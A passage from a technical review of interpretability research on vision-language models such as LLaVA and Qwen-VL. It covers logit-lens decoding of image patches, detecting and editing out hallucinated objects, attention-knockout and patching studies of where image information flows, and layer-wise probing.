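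The researchers picked the best layer separately for each image, which raises the 23.7% figure, but they counted only exact category names, which lowers it. In the other study from that month, *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) found that the lens identified some COCO categories much better than others. They suspect that patches showing a person often decode to "doctor", "skier" or "girl", whereas a banana has no common name besides "banana". Most patches of an object did not decode to its name in any single layer, so a map of the image made from top words has many gaps.

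A decoded word may also have nothing to do with its own patch. In a photograph of a bunch of apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, as if they held the count. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens of those patches with the average token, the numbers still appeared at some positions, so they could not have come from the visual tokens there. Either attention brought them in from earlier positions, or the language model tends to produce numbers at such places regardless of the patch. Neo and colleagues lean towards thinking they are artefacts of the language model's processing. The model's description also stayed largely the same after the replacement, so there is no sign that the model uses these numbers to count.

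### How the words come and go with depth

In *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) used the logit lens to decode visual tokens at every layer for 400 images from COCO and 400 from Winoground, a set of carefully matched pictures and captions. At each layer they measured recall, the share of words in the human captions that appeared among the decoded words. Recall rose from 0.10 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then fell from about layer 33.

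The paper studies InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 but does not say which model produced this curve. It is probably InstructBLIP, because the paper lists LLaVA among the models that future work should include. The curve spans about 40 layers, which fits the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, not the 32-layer version in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Wei's later thesis, *Investigating Multimodal Interaction in Vision Large Language Models* (2025), plots separate curves for the two models, both with Vicuna-13B, and reports that visual tokens match the text better in the middle-to-late layers than in the early ones.

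If the curve does come from InstructBLIP, the visual tokens do not correspond to individual patches, and the decoded words could depend on the question because the connector uses it. Wei tested for this dependence by changing the instruction and found almost no difference in how many decoded words were correct.

Layer 32 of 40 is 80% of the way through the model, the same as Neo and colleagues' average for the best layer in LLaVA. By both measures, which probably come from different models, patches are easiest to decode well past the middle but before the end.

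Wei and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theory of four phases. Besides recall, they computed the average cosine similarity between the visual states $v_i$ and the text states $w_j$ at each layer:

$$s^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\left(v_i^{(\ell)}, w_j^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of visual and text tokens. This similarity rises in the first few layers, dips between about layers 3 and 10, rises steeply and falls again at the end. They interpret these stages as early alignment, separate processing of image and text, exchange between the two, and preparation of the output. (The thesis, which covers four models, describes three stages instead.) Similarity is weak evidence of exchange, however, since the states at the image positions can grow more like the text's without receiving anything from the question.

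The last layers may still hold image content even though recall falls there. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the lens to patches at layers 26 to 28 and mostly got commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that text states have in common, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples, but they suggest that a patch can retain image content even when its top word is a comma. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that the lens also sometimes returns a likely next word, such as "potato" for a patch showing a couch.

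No single layer is best for decoding everything in an image. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) tracked the words decoded from patches inside three labelled objects across layers. The patches of a plate gave nothing useful until the middle layers, then decoded to "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name ranked at the top in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. Reading only layer 16, for example, could therefore miss a word that appears in another layer.

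### Catching objects that are not there

Vision-language models often mention objects that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues used the lens to catch them. Their idea was that if a caption mentions a chair, then some patch should decode to "chair". For an object $o$, they took the highest probability that the lens gave its name at any image position $i$ and any layer $\ell$:

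$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_i^{\ell})_o$$

$c_o$ is called the model's internal confidence. If an object's name consists of several tokens, $c_o$ is based on the most probable one. In one example, LLaVA described a man and a girl on a horse and added a bench and a dining table in the background. Its internal confidence was 96% for the horse and 2% for the dining table.

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on captions that the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP wrote for 5,000 COCO images. They counted an object as invented if the human annotations did not include it. As a baseline, they used the probability that the model assigned to the object's word in its own output. They compared the two by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a real object scores higher than an invented one and would be 0.5 for random scores.

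| Model | Output probability | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the output probability was close to useless, while the patches contained a real signal. This is good evidence that image-position states can contain information about the image that the final output does not reveal. The patches' advantage was smaller in LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, two more advanced models tested on 500 images, because their output probabilities were more informative. The score is the maximum over all layers, so the test does not favour any particular depth.

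The same scores can show where an object is. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA name the main object in ImageNet photographs, scored every patch for that name and marked the patches above a threshold. The overlap between the marked and true regions averaged 54.3% of their combined area, compared with 39.3% for a map made from the language model's attention. But a method that used only the CLIP encoder reached 53.6%, so most of this ability to locate objects seems to come from the encoder, and the language model's layers seem mainly to preserve the location information and link it to a word.

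Two CVPR 2026 papers refine the approach. According to *Same Attention, Different Truths*, real and invented objects attract equally strong attention to the image in the middle-to-late layers, so attention alone cannot separate them. The patches that receive this attention decode to the object's name only if the object is real. The paper distinguishes two causes of invented objects. Sometimes a region of the image resembles the object, and masking that region removes the error. In other cases the object usually occurs in such scenes, and the error persists after masking. In *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn against adding up evidence over the whole image, because an invented word can correlate weakly with many scattered patches and reach a high total. Taking the maximum over patches, as $c_o$ does, avoids this problem.

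### Editing the patches to remove them

Jiang and colleagues also tried to remove invented objects by changing the states. They ran the object's name through the language model as text and saved the hidden state of its last token, $t$. Then, at one layer and every image position, they subtracted part of the state that points in the direction of $t$:

$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} - \alpha\,\frac{h_i^{\ell}\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } h_i^{\ell}\cdot t > 0$$

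The edit multiplies the state's dot product with $t$ by $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $t$ exactly. For LLaVA, the researchers used $\alpha = 3.5$, which turns a dot product of 2 into −5. This erases "chair" from the patches and also pushes them in the opposite direction. The researchers took $t$ from layer 21 and edited layer 19 of 32, at 59% depth.

When Jiang and colleagues tried to remove objects one at a time from LLaVA's captions, they succeeded with 86% of the invented objects but only 7% of the real ones. The rates for InstructBLIP were 83% and 16%. They conclude that invented objects are easier to remove because they are only weakly present in the patches.

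The overall improvement was smaller than these rates suggest. When the researchers tried to remove all the known invented objects from each of LLaVA's captions at once, 73% of them disappeared. But the total number of invented objects fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348, so the new captions must have introduced others. The number of correctly mentioned objects stayed almost the same.

That experiment used human annotations to decide what to remove. In practice a system has to detect the errors itself, so Jiang and colleagues also tested removing every object with internal confidence below 0.1 in LLaVA and 0.2 in InstructBLIP. Across 500 new images, invented objects fell from 583 to 444 in LLaVA and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP, a 25.7% reduction for the latter. The baseline here is beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences at once while generating text. With the simplest method,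 which always takes the most probable word, LLaVA invented 532 objects, so the reduction from that baseline is about 17%. OPERA, an earlier method that penalises certain attention patterns during generation, reached 462. The edit also helped the two more advanced models. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 23.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% in Cambrian-1.

Changing the states at the image positions changed what the model wrote, which shows that a word's direction at the patches can influence a caption. This is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because such a large edit may suppress the word in a way that ordinary processing never does.

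The best layers also differed between models. In a search over all combinations of layers, LLaVA did best when both the edit and the word vector used middle layers. InstructBLIP did best with an edit at layer 1 and a word vector from layer 2, and most other combinations caused it to lose real objects. Jiang and colleagues think the difference may come from training, since LLaVA's language model was fine-tuned on images and InstructBLIP's stayed frozen.

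### Checking a whole answer

The logit lens can confirm that something in the image is green, but not that the object in question is. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, illustrate this with a person in a green jacket. When asked about the person's hair, the model answers "Green", and this error passes a check with the lens because the jacket's patches decode to "green". They trace the problem to the unembedding matrix, whose row for "green" is the same whether the word describes hair or a jacket. The matrix also has no single row for "looking at the television" or the text on a street sign.

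Their method, ContextualLens, replaces the fixed row with the states of the answer's own words. These states come after the image and the question, so they can reflect what the question was about. The method averages the states of the $k$ answer tokens at layer $\ell_T$, compares the average with each patch $j$ at layer $\ell_I$, and keeps the best match:

$$\text{score} = \max_{j}\ \cos\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{\text{answer},i}^{\ell_T},\ h_{\text{patch},j}^{\ell_I}\right)$$

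A low score suggests that the image does not support the answer. Phukan and colleagues tested this on seven kinds of question from a hallucination benchmark. For each kind, they used 250 questions to choose the layers and another 250 for the test. They measured average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. A random ranking scores well if most answers are correct, so each row of the table needs its own baseline. The figures are for Qwen2-VL-7B.

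| Kind of question | Random ranking | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute, often colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Spatial relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
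| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

The logit lens was close to random for attributes, comparisons and relations, as the objection predicts. ContextualLens beat it in every row, but its lead over the plain output probability was less consistent. In Qwen2-VL, that lead was clear for attributes and comparisons but tiny for relations and text. In the second model, InternLM-XComposer2, the two methods tied on relations at 0.755, and the output probability was well ahead on text in images, at 0.856 against 0.772. So for text and relations, ContextualLens corrects much of the logit lens's weakness but does not clearly improve on the output probability, which the model already provides.

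Counting still fails in both models. Phukan and colleagues point out that a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two". For one question about how many people were in a picture, the answers "3" and "2" scored 0.891 and 0.892.

The method can also locate the evidence for an answer. It averages the patch states inside every possible rectangle and returns the rectangle whose average is closest to the answer's average state. On two sets of questions with marked evidence, one about text in images and one from people with visual impairments, these boxes were often more precise than regions selected patch by patch. They could miss much of an object, since a small part of it can be enough to answer a question about its colour.

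The answer and patch states that ContextualLens compares are not independent. Attention has already added image information to the answer's states, so they may resemble the patches the model attended to, and score highly, even when the answer is wrong.

Phukan and colleagues say the answer states come from the middle layers, but the layers they selected for the patches and the answer are further apart than that suggests. For InternLM-XComposer2, the combination that consistently ranked in the top two used patches from layer 13 and the answer from layer 27. Selecting layers without using the category under test changed the scores little, except for text in images, where the score fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

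## Blocking attention to find where image and question combine

Image patches in LLaVA-1.5 decode to sensible words at about 80% of the model's depth, but the model may have stopped using them by then. It could have copied the relevant information into the question positions much earlier. Attention knockout can test this, because information can leave a patch only through attention. Zhang and colleagues used this method to find which connections between the image, the question and the last position affect the answer, and at which layers.

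### Two transfers from image to question

They took their questions from GQA, whose photographs have detailed annotations of objects and relations. They chose six types of question that LLaVA-1.5-13B usually answers correctly, with an average of about 920 questions per type.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood | 1,000 |
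| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | Is the door right or left of the bed? | Right | 964 |
| Compare attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color | 570 |
| Combine objects logically | Are there either women or men that are running? | No | 991 |
| Name a position | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left | 1,000 |

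The analysis covered only questions the model got right, so the results describe how it reaches correct answers and may not apply to its mistakes.

LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40 layers. Zhang and colleagues blocked one connection at a time in a window of nine layers, moved the window through the model, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer. A result reported for layer 10 therefore comes from blocking the connection in roughly layers 6 to 14.

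Stopping the last position from attending to the question in the middle layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 30% when the model had to choose an attribute. Stopping it from attending to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on questions about spatial position. So for most of these questions, information about the image seems to reach the last position through the question.

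The next experiment stopped the question positions from attending to the image. Blocking this attention in the earliest layers, about 0 to 4, lowered the probability by about 60% on average. A second, smaller drop appeared around layer 10. It averaged about 21% for four of the six kinds of question and was weaker for comparisons and logical combinations. Both drops appeared with windows of 1 to 15 layers, although wider windows gradually merged them.

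To see what information moves at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches containing an object mentioned in the question from the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object's patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question positions first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant object. The evidence is stronger for the second step, around layer 10, because blocking the smaller group of patches had the larger effect there. In the first step, the larger effect came from blocking the patches outside the object, which are usually more numerous, so blocking them may disturb the computation simply by removing more attention.

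Information also seems to collect at some of the answer options. When a question ends in "wood or metal?", the last position draws mainly on the correct option. Blocking attention to that option lowers the probability of the right answer, while blocking attention to the wrong one raises it. Around layer 10, the correct option also receives much more information from the image than the wrong one. If the question about the ironing photograph were "Is the shirt yellow or blue?", information would probably collect at the word "yellow". In relation questions, the options come in the middle of the sentence, and the correct one matters less.

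Zhang and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the last position. Around the middle of the model, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the kind of question. It later fell back to almost nothing, while the probability of the capitalised form rose after about layer 20. For the man's shirt, the sequence would be "yellow" and then "Yellow". This is direct evidence for a modest version of the claim that late layers specialise in output, because here they change the form of an answer the model has already reached.

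Three other LLaVA models gave broadly similar results. The first drop was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which uses a different language model, the two drops looked like one, although the rest of the image still mattered earlier than the object. That model also skipped the lower-case stage, perhaps because it outputs a line break before its answer.

If the question tokens already carry the relevant image information by the middle layers, the model should work without the image patches after that. Zhang and colleagues removed the patches from the last 20 layers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model. Accuracy on six sets of questions did not change, and inference took about 40% less time. So for short answers like these, the patches are hardly necessary at the depth where the logit lens decodes them best.

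### Reading an object directly from its patches

Neo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that the last position does read the patches directly. They used their 100 questions of the form "What is on the bed?" and again started the model's answer with "It is a". For each way of blocking attention, the table gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

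| Patches hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent patches | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other patches | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The object's patches matter most in layers 15 to 24, at 47% to 75% depth. The rest of the image matters mainly in the first ten layers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar order for the question positions. The sample is small. Judging by the percentages from the earlier test on these questions, about 90 answers were initially correct, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.89 is about six questions.

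These results conflict less than they seem to. Even with the object and its neighbours hidden at every layer, the model still gave two thirds of the answers, so it had other ways to identify most objects. Neo and colleagues show that a direct route sometimes matters, but not that it is the main one. They did not block the question from the image, so they did not measure how much an indirect route contributed.

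The choice of metric cannot explain the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues measured probability, which can fall from 90% to 63% without changing the answer. Neo and colleagues counted changed answers, which is usually a less sensitive measure, yet only they found a clear direct effect.

Task and prompt are better explanations. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested both with activation patching. They ran a model on two images with the same question but different correct answers, then copied states from the second run into the first. If $\tilde{y}$ is the answer for the second image, they measured

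$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{first}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{second}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{first}}(\tilde{y})}$$

A score of 1 means that the copied states changed the answer completely, and 0 means that they had no effect.

In a test on Qwen3-VL-4B, Salazar and colleagues replaced the question's states at every layer and left the image unchanged, so that the two disagreed. When the task was to identify an object, the model's answer matched the image in 97% of 61 pairs built from Neo and colleagues' questions. When the task was to describe where one object was relative to another, the answer matched the question's states in 91% of 959 pairs. The model therefore gets an object's identity from the image patches and a spatial relation from the question's states. To locate a single object, it used the patches when the image contained only one coloured shape,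 but when the image was a photograph it used the question's states 90% of the time. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model must first identify which object the question refers to.

The prompt also affects the route the information takes. When they listed the possible answers in an object question, part of the information moved through the text, though accuracy hardly changed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three of the six kinds of question list their options. Blocking the direct route had a visible effect on only one kind, questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?", which do not list options.

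Salazar and colleagues also found that when they blocked the direct route, the models switched to the route through the text and kept performing well. The question positions may have compensated in the same way in GQA, which weakens the evidence that the last position does not use the image there. This does not affect the finding that cutting the question off from the image seriously harms performance.

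### What happens when the question needs outside knowledge

Before either knockout study, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) examined questions that require a fact from the model's training as well as the image, such as "Which city is this building located in?" asked about a photograph of the Space Needle. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which makes the image irrelevant, and then copied states from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the answer "Seattle".

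In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward outputs of layers 1 to 4 at the position of "this building" had the largest effect. In the text-only Vicuna model, the corresponding effect came from layers 4 to 7. This fits the idea that image information moves into the question early. Zhang and colleagues found a compatible result when they switched off the feed-forward networks at the question positions. They decoded those positions into words at the end and measured the overlap with the original words, as shared words divided by all words in either set. Switching off the feed-forward networks in a window starting at the first layer reduced this overlap by about 90%, and switching off attention in the same window reduced it by about 60%.

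However, the experiment could not have detected a direct route from the image patches. The two runs differ only in the question, and the image comes first, so the states at the image positions are identical in both runs and copying them changes nothing.

Basu and colleagues traced the image separately with a measure called attention contribution. For the effect of position $j$ on position $i$ at layer $\ell$, it adds up what every head passes on:

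$$a_{ij}^{\ell} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\,\left(h_j^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h}\right) W_O^{\ell,h}$$

Here $A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight of head $h$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine the vector the head adds. The last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens contributed most to the phrase "this building", mainly in the first layer. Attention in the middle layers then passed information from the phrase to the last position.

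Neo and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the model summarises the whole image in its last patches, by stopping the last row of patches from attending to the others. No answers changed, whatever the depth of the block. So the language model does not depend on making such a summary to name objects. But the vision encoder might already have put information about the whole image into those patches, which the block would not have prevented.

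### Longer answers and a larger model

The experiments so far all required answers of only a word or two. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B, whose language model has 80 layers, to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. They used GPT-4 to list the objects in each description, then compared the lists from before and after blocking attention. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the original objects that remained with the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original. In a check with human raters, GPT-4 was correct about 95% of the time when judging whether a description mentioned an object.

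When the words of the description could not attend to the patches at any layer, the score was 0.4. For example, the model still mentioned a cat in a sink but left out the toothpaste. The image could reach the description only through the states of the prompt "describe the image", so those states must have contained a rough summary of it.

The reverse block let the description attend to the patches but not the prompt. The score fell to zero, and the model's outputs were apologies that it couldn't describe images. Kaduri and colleagues take the zero as evidence that the prompt's summary of the image is essential. But the model may not have detected that there was an image, in which case the score doesn't show how much of the scene the prompt normally stores.

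They then allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, between 25% and 50% depth. The score was between 0.75 and 0.81 depending on the block, close to the practical ceiling of about 0.8 set by noise in the comparison. Blocking attention to the image after layer 40 made almost no difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, layers 4 to 20 carried most of the information, which is a larger share of the model's layers.

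In a further test, Kaduri and colleagues kept only the states of the prompt "describe the image", discarded the image patches, and asked new yes/no questions. The model got 74% right on the type of scene but 47% on colours, where guessing would give 50%. Adding back the 5% of patches that had received the most attention at each layer raised the colour score to 80%, against 87% with the full image. So the model seems to collect the gist of a picture in a general prompt, while details such as the colour of a shirt stay in the patches until a question requires them. If the question names the shirt, the model can collect its colour earlier, as in GQA.

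How much the model needs the image may also change as it writes, because earlier words can contain the relevant information. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) studies this by starting the block at a chosen word of the answer as well as at a chosen layer. *From Vision to Language* instead applies the block to every layer at once, separately for different parts of the prompt. This shows which words depend on the image, but not at which layers.

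### Attention weights and gradients give different layers

Some studies of information flow do not rely mainly on blocking. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the error $\mathcal{L}$ would change if that weight changed slightly:

$$I_{\ell} = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

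The product estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention from the question to the image was most important in layers 1 to 3, while attention among the patches was more important in layers 8 to 16.

Setting the attention weights between question and image to zero tests whether information passes between them in the early layers. Doing this in the first five layers changed the answers much more than doing it in the last five. Cutting the image off from randomly chosen positions had little effect, which makes it less likely that the answers changed merely because the model was disturbed.

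Yin and colleagues conclude that most visual information enters the question in the first few layers, but their finding about the later layers complicates this. Attention among patches can affect the answer only if a question or answer position attends to those patches afterwards. If this attention matters in layers 8 to 16, information must still be moving from the image to the text at that depth or later. This agrees with the second transfer in GQA and with the direct route for naming objects.

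Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *FlowMM*, seem to find the opposite of an early transfer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they measured the share of attention that crosses between image and text:

$$\rho^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{A_{v\to t}^{\ell,h} + A_{t\to v}^{\ell,h}}{A^{\ell,h}}$$

The two terms in the numerator sum the attention from visual to text tokens and from text to visual tokens, and $A^{\ell,h}$ is the total attention. This share was low in the early layers and rose with depth. Li and colleagues infer that shallow layers process visual and text tokens separately and deeper layers combine them.

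Li and colleagues' ratio counts flow in both directions between image and text, whereas Zhang and colleagues blocked only the flow from image to text. This matters because some of the tasks interleave several images with text, so later images can attend to earlier words. Li and colleagues showed that the pattern is relevant to how the model works by compressing its stored attention states. When they merged image and text states only in layers with a high ratio, performance stayed close to normal, but reversing the rule cut accuracy on one task by about half. However, this doesn't show at which layer the information needed for an answer moves.

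An attention weight alone is weak evidence of how much a patch affects the answer, because the update also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. If that vector is close to zero, a head can put 60% of its attention on a patch and add almost nothing from it to the state. The contribution measure used by Basu and colleagues corrects for this, but it does not show whether later layers use what the head adds. Gradients take later layers into account, but they are only reliable for estimating the effect of small changes.

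Gradients and knockouts can disagree. Suppose the score for "yellow" is the larger of two numbers, 3.0 from the shirt's patches (the direct route) and 2.9 from the word "shirt". A slight change to the first number changes the score by the same amount, so the gradient method estimates that removing the direct route would lower the score by 3.0. An actual knockout lowers it by only 0.1, because the score then comes from the word "shirt". The gradient describes the normal run, but the knockout measures how well the model performs without the connection. Patching, in Salazar and colleagues' experiments, leaves both connections in place and changes the information they carry, so it is the better test of normal use.

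The same redundancy exists among attention heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing one head at a time could not identify the important ones, because their function is spread across several heads. A method that considers heads together located the most important ones in the middle-to-late layers, later than the early transfer in LLaVA.

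### Models with other designs

Most of these results come from models with a connector, like LLaVA. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared three such models with three "native" ones (SOLO, EVE and SAIL), which learn to process images and text together in one network. They added random noise to the hidden states in either layers 0 to 7 or layers 16 to 32, then measured accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

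Early noise lowered the native models' scores by 21 to 24 percentage points, and late noise lowered them by 11 to 14. In the models with a connector, early noise lowered scores by 9 to 13 points and late noise by 18 to 20. Zhu and Wu conclude that native models combine image and text earlier. The late condition disturbed 17 layers and the early one only 8, which may account for some of the connector models' sensitivity to late noise but makes the native models' sensitivity to early noise more convincing. However, the noise affected more than the connection between image and text, so the experiment measures how fragile the layers are, and fusion is only one possible reason for that fragility.

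Zhu and Wu also compared the visual states at each layer with those at the input. In the connector models, the states stayed similar to the input through the early layers and changed later, while in the native models they began to change much sooner. The connector result is compatible with an early transfer in LLaVA, since the question tokens can take in information from the patches before the patch states change much.

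The models in that comparison differ in their training as well as their design. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, avoided this by training several designs on the same data. One design places visual tokens in the input sequence, as LLaVA does, and another supplies image features again at each layer through the language model's existing attention. The two gave similar amounts of attention to the image at each depth, but the LLaVA-style design performed better, especially at reading text in images.

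This is good evidence that attention weights do not measure how useful the information is. Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute the gap to fine detail, which visual tokens can build up only by passing through the layers and attending to one another. When they filtered the finest spatial detail out of the visual states, the LLaVA-style models lost the most accuracy on charts and text, mainly with the filter in the middle layers.

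The layers in which the LLaVA-style design attended to the image also depended on the task. Attention to the image was concentrated in the shallow layers for general questions, but stayed high through the middle and deep layers when the task was to read text. Removing the image patches halfway through a model may therefore hurt performance on scanned documents but not on GQA.

Newer models add further complications. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, a design that feeds image features into several layers of the language model instead of only its input (*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, 2026). *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) examined attention from the end of a question to the relevant part of the image, using layers 12 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B (33% to 64% of the depth) but layers 35 to 51 of 64 in Qwen3-VL-32B (55% to 80%). So "the middle layers" may not refer to the same part of two models, even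 within one family.

The table lists the layers found in each study. Percentages give the depth where the number of layers is known.

| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Knockout, image to question | 0–4 (0–10%) and around 10 (25%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Knockout, question to last position | Middle layers |
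| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Knockout, object's patches to last position | 15–24 (47–75%) |
| Salazar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Patching, spatial relations | Image to question in intermediate layers |
| Salazar and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Patching, naming objects | Patches to last position in later layers |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | Patching after a change to the question | 1–4 (3–13%) |
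| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Knockout, image to all text | 20–40 (25–50%) |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Knockout, image to all text | 4–20 (13–63%) |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention times gradient, image to question | 1–3 (3–9%) |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention times gradient, among patches | 8–16 (25–50%) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Share of attention between image and text | Rises with depth |
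| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | LLaVA-style model with Qwen2.5-0.5B | Attention from answer to image | Shallow for general questions, through the deep layers for reading text |
| Zhu and Wu | Three models with a connector | Damage from noise | Greater in 16–32 than in 0–7 |
| Zhu and Wu | Three native models | Damage from noise | Greater in 0–7 than in 16–32 |

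## Probing each layer with reworded questions

Attention knockout locates the layers where information has to pass between positions, but it doesn't show what a state represents once the information has arrived. To study this, Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a linear probe at each layer while the model answered one fixed question, then changed the question and checked at which layers the probes stopped working.

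### Training on one question, testing on others

Yu and Lee used ImageNet photographs of dogs. For each photograph, they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Does this image show an animal?", told it to answer yes or no, and kept only the images that got a confident yes. At each of the 32 layers, they trained a probe to predict the dog's breed from the state at the last position. The model doesn't need the breed to answer the question. They chose breed because dog breeds are hard to tell apart, so even small changes in the states should affect the probe. Every image got the same question, so the wording could not reveal the breed.

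They then tested the same probes, without retraining, on new photographs with altered questions. They counted only the cases where the model gave the expected answer to both versions.

| What changed | Example | Expected answer | What a drop in accuracy is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature" | Yes | The layer combines the image with the exact words of the question |
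| Concept | "animal" becomes "plane" | No | The layer represents what the question asks, or the answer |
| Answer format | yes/no becomes 1/0 | 1 | The layer represents the word to output |

Changing the concept also changes the answer, so a drop there has two possible causes. The format change is meant to separate them. If the model's state encodes the answer "yes" but not yet a specific output token, that state should be much the same whether the model goes on to output "Yes" or "1".

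In layers 1 to 4, changing the question hardly affected accuracy. In the middle layers, accuracy became very sensitive to wording, and replacing the verb "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40% at layer 13. From about layer 14, accuracy on the reworded questions recovered to the level of the original question, while accuracy on the plane question stayed low. With the 1/0 format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell.

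Yu and Lee divided the model into four stages on this basis. They found nearly the same pattern in LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3, but different stage boundaries in Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Share of depth | Qwen2-VL-7B | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 3–13% | 1 | 4% |
| Combining image and wording | 5–11 | 16–34% | 2–10 | 7–36% |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 | 38–47% | 10–20 | 36–71% |
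| Formatting the answer | 16–32 | 50–100% | 21–28 | 75–100% |

The stage boundaries are approximate, since the paper gives two ranges for LLaVA's second stage. The stage covers layers 5 to 11 in the summary of results, but 5 to 13 in the introduction and conclusion, which overlaps with the reasoning stage. If it ends at layer 11, the 40% drop at layer 13, the clearest sign of sensitivity to wording, falls in the reasoning stage.

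Yu and Lee attribute Qwen2-VL's longer reasoning stage to its language model. LLaVA-NeXT uses up to four times as many visual tokens as LLaVA-1.5 and was trained on different data, yet its stages occur at nearly the same layers. But Qwen2-VL also differs from both LLaVA models in how it encodes images and in its training data, so three models are too few to identify the cause.

### Why a probe can fail when the information is still there

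Suppose that rewording the question adds the same vector $d$ to the state for every photograph. If a linear probe's score for breed $b$ was $s_b = w_b \cdot h + c_b$, it becomes

$$s_b' = s_b + w_b \cdot d$$

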